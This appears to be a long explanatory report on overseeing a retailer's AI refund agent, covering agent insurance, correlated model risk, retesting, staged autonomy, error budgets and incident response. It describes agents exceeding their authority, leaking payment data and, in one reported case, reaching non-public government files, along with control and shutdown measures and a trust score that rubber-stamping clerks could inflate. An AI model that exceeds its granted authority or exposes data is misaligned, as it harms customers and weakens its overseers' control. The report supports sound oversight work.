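Each insurer decides whether to use the forms, and a lawyer Jergler interviewed says a growing number are asking state regulators for permission. A wrong refund is neither an injury nor damage to property, so the forms make little difference to the retailer's routine failures. Their effect on disclosures is less clear, because "personal and advertising injury" usually includes publishing material that violates somebody's privacy. An email containing a stranger's card number might fit that description, although many general policies already exclude data breaches.

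AI Central, a newsletter, argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government because an exclusion takes effect when a policy renews, without a new law. It is right about the speed, but an exclusion applies to well-tested and untested agents alike. A company that loses its cover has a reason to worry about its agent, but it doesn't learn what would make the agent good enough. Insurers set a minimum standard only if they make cover or lower premiums depend on how good the agent is.

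Policies written for agents can do this. Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to sell one to small and medium-sized businesses from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, the policy covers losses when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. It can pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and claims by other people. The first two triggers make sense only if someone has written down what the agent may do and which actions need approval. The retailer could point to its $500 cap, but a business that told its agent to "sort out my inbox" might struggle to show that the agent had exceeded its authority.

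Ordinary cyber insurance fits agents less well. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as somebody getting into a system without permission. When the refund agent emails a card number to the wrong customer, nobody has broken in, because the retailer gave the agent permission to send emails.

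Insurance conditions can also come from outside the policy. According to AI Central, QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act only for companies that can demonstrate compliance with the Act's governance framework. AIUC has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, and certification depends on an audit of safeguards and on tests that try to make the agent misbehave. This is a sensible basis for insurance because the insurer gets evidence about the agent before setting a price. A retailer that buys a certified agent should still ask for the results behind the certificate. It also has to test its own permissions and refund policy, because a certificate for the developer's product wouldn't cover them.

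*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes an insurance market that is split on covering AI and has no clear standard, so buyers can't yet rely on standard coverage.

### Why one faulty model is hard to insure

Insurance depends on most customers not having losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 10% chance of a $500,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, costing $500 million, and will rarely see more than 1,100. Annual premiums of $75,000 per retailer bring in $750 million, which comfortably covers the claims.

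Now suppose that all 10,000 retailers use the same model, and the losses come from a fault in it that has a one-in-ten chance of appearing each year. The average loss is still $500 million a year, but the insurer owes $5 billion in any year the fault appears and nothing in other years. If the fault appears in the first year, the insurer has only $750 million in premiums to pay with. Rooprai and Saini cite a Munich Re estimate that the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year.

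Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon makes the same distinction. AI Central reports that he thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but can't price the risk that a failure in a widely used model causes thousands of claims at once. He calls this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Insurers normally deal with this by spreading their customers out, for example by not insuring every house on one flood plain. That helps less here, because so many companies build on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even if the 10,000 retailers were split equally among three models, a fault in one of them would cost almost $1.7 billion.

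Limits enforced by ordinary software help more, because they hold even when every copy of the model fails at once. If each of the 10,000 agents had the retailer's cap of $20,000 a day, a fault in all of them would cost at most $200 million a day in payments. An insurer would therefore have good reason to first require a payment cap and a quick way to stop the agent, and only then ask how accurate the agent is. The only equally simple limit on data disclosure is to keep the data away from the agent.

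### Setting a limit when nobody else does

The laws and official guidance leave the deployer without a maximum failure rate for its agent:

| Source | Force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | A duty to choose limits and to judge the remaining risk |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The same | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider must declare |
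| AI Act, Article 26 | The same | A process: oversight, monitoring and logs |
| EN 18286 | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance | A process for managing quality |
| NIST's ten principles | Voluntary | Design rules for identity and access |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | A process for assessing and controlling risk |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | One tribunal's decision | Reasonable care |
| Insurance | Contract | Whatever the policy's price and conditions require |

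It is reasonable that these rules don't set a failure rate, since no single rate suits every use and a legislature would be slow to correct a bad one. But a rival of the retailer could accept 10% wrong refusals without breaking any of the rules above, and customers would find out only by being refused. A regulator or trade body could set rates for one use at a time, starting where failures hurt outsiders most. Insurers' claims records would be a good source of figures.

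In the meantime, the retailer's own limit on wrong refusals may be the only one a court or an insurer sees. A company that avoided setting a limit would still have refused customers wrongly, and it would have much less evidence that it had taken care. Some lawyers might still advise against writing the limit down, because a limit of 1% means that the retailer expected to refuse up to 100 customers a month who were owed money, and a customer's lawyer could make that sound callous. The retailer can reply that its clerks wrongly refused the same share, that it tested the agent on 2,200 requests before launch, and that anyone who complains gets a second decision from a person.

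## Keeping the standard in force after deployment

The refund agent that passed its tests in March may have changed by June. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model and the software that coordinates them, and somebody can change any of these without thinking of the result as a new agent. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the model's provider has updated the model without notice. A retailer that had stopped measuring would probably learn of such a drop from its customers. Customers and fraudsters also change their behaviour, so the failure rate can rise even if the agent stays the same.

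### Which changes void which results

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to an agent's components, such as its prompt, tools, model or knowledge base. Rerunning every test would be wasteful, because most changes undermine only some of the evidence. If the model changes, the retailer's figures on wrong decisions no longer apply, but the database will still block the agent from seeing card numbers.

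| What changes | Results that no longer count | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings or prompt | Everything measured about the agent's behaviour | The 2,200-request test, the payment-data conversations and the attempts to cheat the agent |
| Refund policy | The answer key and the results for affected requests | A new sample of those requests, judged under the new policy |
| Tools, permissions or databases | The inventory, the claim that the agent cannot read card numbers, and results for tasks that use the changed tools | Inspection of permissions, attempts to get around them, and a sample of those tasks |
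| Payment software or card-number filter | Results for that control | Tests of the caps, delay, filter or emergency stop |
| Clerks' screen or workload | The share of errors that clerks catch | Planted errors |
| Customers, such as a new country or twice the volume | The failure rate and the limit per request for disclosures | A fresh random sample and the calculation of the limit |
| Methods of fraud | Results of attempts to cheat the agent | New attempts that use those methods |

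The last two changes can happen without the retailer doing anything, so it should also repeat those tests at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months.

The full test takes about 180 hours of clerks' time, which is too much for a corrected typo in the prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a "frozen" suite, a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically after each change. This catches large drops in performance with little effort. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario. For the refund agent, such a fall would mean going from 2% wrong decisions to 12%, so a suite of that size can block a change that does this much damage but can't confirm that the agent meets the 3% limit. The suite also becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the prompt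 until the agent passes.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive," to pass and fail. If the agent gets 25 of 1,000 requests wrong, its observed failure rate is 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 3.7%. If the result is inconclusive, the retailer should test more requests and decide beforehand how many.

An overall error rate can also hide much worse performance on one kind of request. Suppose a new model gets 20% of gift card requests wrong instead of 2%. Those requests are 5% of the traffic, so the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.9% and stays within the limit. *CASPER* (2026) therefore automates a proposal by Ma and colleagues to look for declines within groups of similar cases. If the retailer checked gift card requests separately, it would easily see the decline, because about 22 of the roughly 110 in its test would be wrong.

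Some agents change themselves by saving lessons from earlier tasks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends this as a way to improve agents. It also warns that learned skills can be wrong or contradict each other, and that nobody has settled who should audit such changes. A saved lesson affects later decisions much as a new line in the prompt would. The retailer could collect proposed lessons, add them once a month and retest the agent before using the updated version.

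### Giving the agent authority in stages

A staged release limits the harm an agent can do while the retailer is still learning how it behaves. The refund agent could go through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beside staff | Proposes decisions on live requests, but only the clerks' decisions take effect | It passes the acceptance tests | The retailer ends the trial if the agent keeps failing |
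| 2. With approval | Talks to customers, while a clerk approves every decision | For a month, the log shows no false claim of payment and no payment data in any message | Either of these occurs |
| 3. Simple returns | Decides alone on single items up to $50, paid for with one card | A month within the 3% limit, plus a passed test on the next kind of request | Wrong decisions clearly exceed 3%, or more than 50 have one cause |
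| 4. Full scope | Decides all permitted requests, with a clerk's approval above $200 | None | The same as for stage 3 |

A disclosure of payment data at any stage stops the agent completely. A new model should also start at stage 1, where it can run beside the old one without affecting customers.

The test on the next kind of request matters because a good record on easy cases is weak evidence of how the agent will do on hard ones. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests are simple returns and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. After a year, it has an excellent record on 96,000 requests. But if it gets 15% of the other requests wrong, giving it all of them would produce 380 wrong decisions a month (80 + 300), well over the limit. The retailer can't learn this from more simple returns, but it can have the agent propose decisions on the harder requests while clerks still decide them. This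 can be slow, since 2,200 gift card requests take more than four months to arrive. The retailer could use older ones or leave gift cards to the clerks.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a similar scheme with four tiers, from read-only access to full access with checks only afterwards. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, based on accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to stay above a threshold for all 50 actions, but it moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum. The threshold for entering a tier is five points higher than the one for leaving it, so an agent near the boundary doesn't keep switching. AWS sells the platform that the scheme runs on and reports no results from using it.

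Slow promotion and immediate demotion are sensible, and so is AWS's decision to enforce the tiers outside the agent's own software. But 50 actions are too few for the retailer. If each refund takes four actions, 50 actions cover about a dozen refunds, and an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong has a 28% chance of getting 12 right in a row. An agent in the lowest tier can only read and list, so it gets permission to write based on a record that includes no write actions. AWS also lowers the maximum safety score when operators reject the agent's proposals, so the score would stay high if clerks approved everything without reading it.

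### An error budget

In site reliability engineering, a discipline developed at Google, engineers who run large online services use an error budget to decide when a service has failed too often. The budget is the amount of failure that the service's target allows. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more often, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

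Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that this settles disputes between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Both sides agree on the target, and a monitoring system measures performance against it. The retailer's customer service department benefits from the agent's savings, so someone outside the department should count the agent's mistakes.

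At 3% of 10,000 requests, the refund agent has a budget of 300 wrong decisions a month. Suppose the retailer finds 360. If the true failure rate were exactly 3% and the mistakes were independent, the monthly count would vary around 300 with a standard deviation of about 17:

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17.1

A count of 360 is about 3.5 standard deviations above 300, which would happen by chance in about one month in 3,000. The retailer should therefore withdraw some of the agent's authority, for example by having clerks approve every decision again.

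A count of 310 is much weaker evidence, because an agent exactly at the limit would exceed 300 in nearly half of all months. The retailer could use two thresholds. If the count passes 300, it makes only repairs to the agent and gives it no new authority. If the count passes 340, which would happen about one month in 100 with an agent at the limit, it moves the agent down a stage. It can do this as soon as the count passes 340, without waiting for the month to end.

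Mistakes that share a cause make the count more variable. If mistakes came in groups of ten, the standard deviation would be about 54, and 360 would be only 1.1 standard deviations above 300. Bad luck could then plausibly explain the excess, but the retailer would still have lost the money, and somebody could look for the cause of each group. Thurgood's policy requires an investigation when a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. For the refund agent, that threshold would be 60 wrong decisions, close to the retailer's limit of 50 from one cause.

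Freezing changes works well for ordinary software because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. A freeze may not help an agent whose failure rate rose because customers started sending different requests or fraudsters found a new trick. In those cases, the retailer has to reduce the agent's authority while looking for a solution.

Google also treats unused budget as room to take more risks. This is reasonable for wrong payments, which cost the retailer its own money. But wrong refusals cost its customers money, so the retailer should keep reducing them even when the agent is within its budget.

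Severe failures shouldn't have this kind of budget. Google contrasts an application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Engineers can repair the first while it runs, but Google considers it appropriate to take the second offline.

### Failures that nobody counts

The retailer can count only the failures it knows about. If it knows of 360 wrong decisions, the agent has exceeded its budget, even if the retailer has missed others. A low count is much less informative. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 200 customers and wrongly refuses 100, of whom 70 complain. If the retailer relies on complaints, it will record 70 failures instead of 300.

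Complaints also arrive late. Suppose half of them come in the month of the decision and half in the next month. If wrong refusals double from 100 to 200 in June, complaints in June rise only from 70 to 105, because 35 of them are about May decisions. The retailer should assign each complaint to the month of the decision and keep updating that month's count.

A random audit finds failures that nobody complains about. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions in a month, and complaints and routine checks reveal that 120 were wrong. Auditors then draw 1,000 of the other 9,880 at random, judge each case without seeing what the agent decided, and find that the agent was wrong in 20, or 2%. At that rate, about 198 of the 9,880 were wrong, so the best estimate for the month is 318 wrong decisions. At five minutes per decision and $30 an hour, the audit costs $2,500.

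The true number could still be from about 250 to 420. Combining three similar months would narrow the range to about 270 to 370 a month, which still includes the limit. An agent this close to its limit is hard to judge, which is a good reason to prefer one comfortably below it.

Huo and colleagues recommend regular expert review of sampled runs, automatic alerts, and a way for users to report failures. Alerts and reports help the retailer find faults quickly, but it shouldn't use them to estimate the failure rate, because they pick out suspicious cases. AWS suggests adding test cases with known answers to live traffic. These can reveal a sudden change within hours, but only in the kinds of request they cover.

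### What to do after a severe failure

If a customer reports that the refund agent emailed her a stranger's card number, the retailer should stop the agent. Card numbers can evidently leak by a route that the retailer had missed or thought it had closed, and the next email might leak another. This holds even though one leak doesn't prove that the agent exceeds its limit, since the one disclosure tolerated in ten years could come early.

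The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 provide a useful sequence for dealing with such incidents:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down undesired activity |
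| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say deployers may also find them applicable. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA emphasising unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Guidance closer to the retailer's situation may follow, as MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering adding a new part to its general incident guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

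To **stop** the refund agent, the retailer has to revoke its access to email, payments and the order database, and stop every other copy. The usual emergency stop, cutting off payments, wouldn't help here because the agent did the harm by email. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer reach any system. The retailer also needs people to take over the 333 requests a day, which take about 28 hours of work at five minutes each. If it has dismissed all its clerks, it will be under pressure to keep a dangerous agent running.

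**Preserve evidence.** Engineers should copy the records before they repair anything, because they may not be able to make the failure happen again. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the same sequence of steps. The model's output can vary even at its least random setting, and the databases it reads may have changed. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence to keep:

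- the prompt and context;
- the available tools;
- the log of actions and decisions;
- the record of who authorised what;
- the output and where it went;
- the configuration.

The retailer can't save a copy of a model it rents, so it should ask the developer to keep that version available. Only the investigators should have access to the evidence, because it will include the leaked card number.

**Repair.** Suppose an engineer finds in the log that the payment service returned a full payment record after an error and the agent copied it into the email. The engineer can remove card data from the service's error messages and add a check on outgoing email. The cause is often harder to find. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, and that even the best models locate such steps with only modest accuracy.

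The retailer should first notify the customer whose card number leaked, so that she can cancel the card. It should also tell the developer and meet any legal duty to inform the authorities. Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) criticises the October practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do recommend notifying affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents, but the practices are voluntary, so victims can't make an organisation follow them. Victims may also wait a long time to be told. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, a government agency, wasn't told until 10 September, 84 days later. The retailer could reduce the risk of such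 a delay for its own customers by promising to tell them within, say, 24 hours of confirming a disclosure.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes the different criticism that countries and organisations have no common record of failures and near misses. The agencies define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't, and they encourage organisations to report these too. If a filter blocks an outgoing email that contains a card number, the retailer has had a near miss. Actual disclosures should be too rare to learn much from, so each near miss is valuable evidence that one of the protections has failed.

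**Showing containment before restarting.** National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the agencies' advice on recovery. Before restarting, an organisation should rebuild the system from versions it has verified, check that monitoring and shutdown work, and confirm, for example by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it. It should also record its decision and the remaining risk it accepts.

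Engineers should feed the recorded error message and the recorded email into the repaired software and check that it removes the card number from the first and blocks the second. Giving the refund agent the same conversation again wouldn't be enough, because it might write a different email. Engineers should then try other card formats and error messages. If the repair works, the agent can restart at stage 2, with a clerk approving every decision and the new check running on every email. A month without the agent would cost the retailer about $34,000 in lost savings, far less than the $500,000 that another disclosure might cost.
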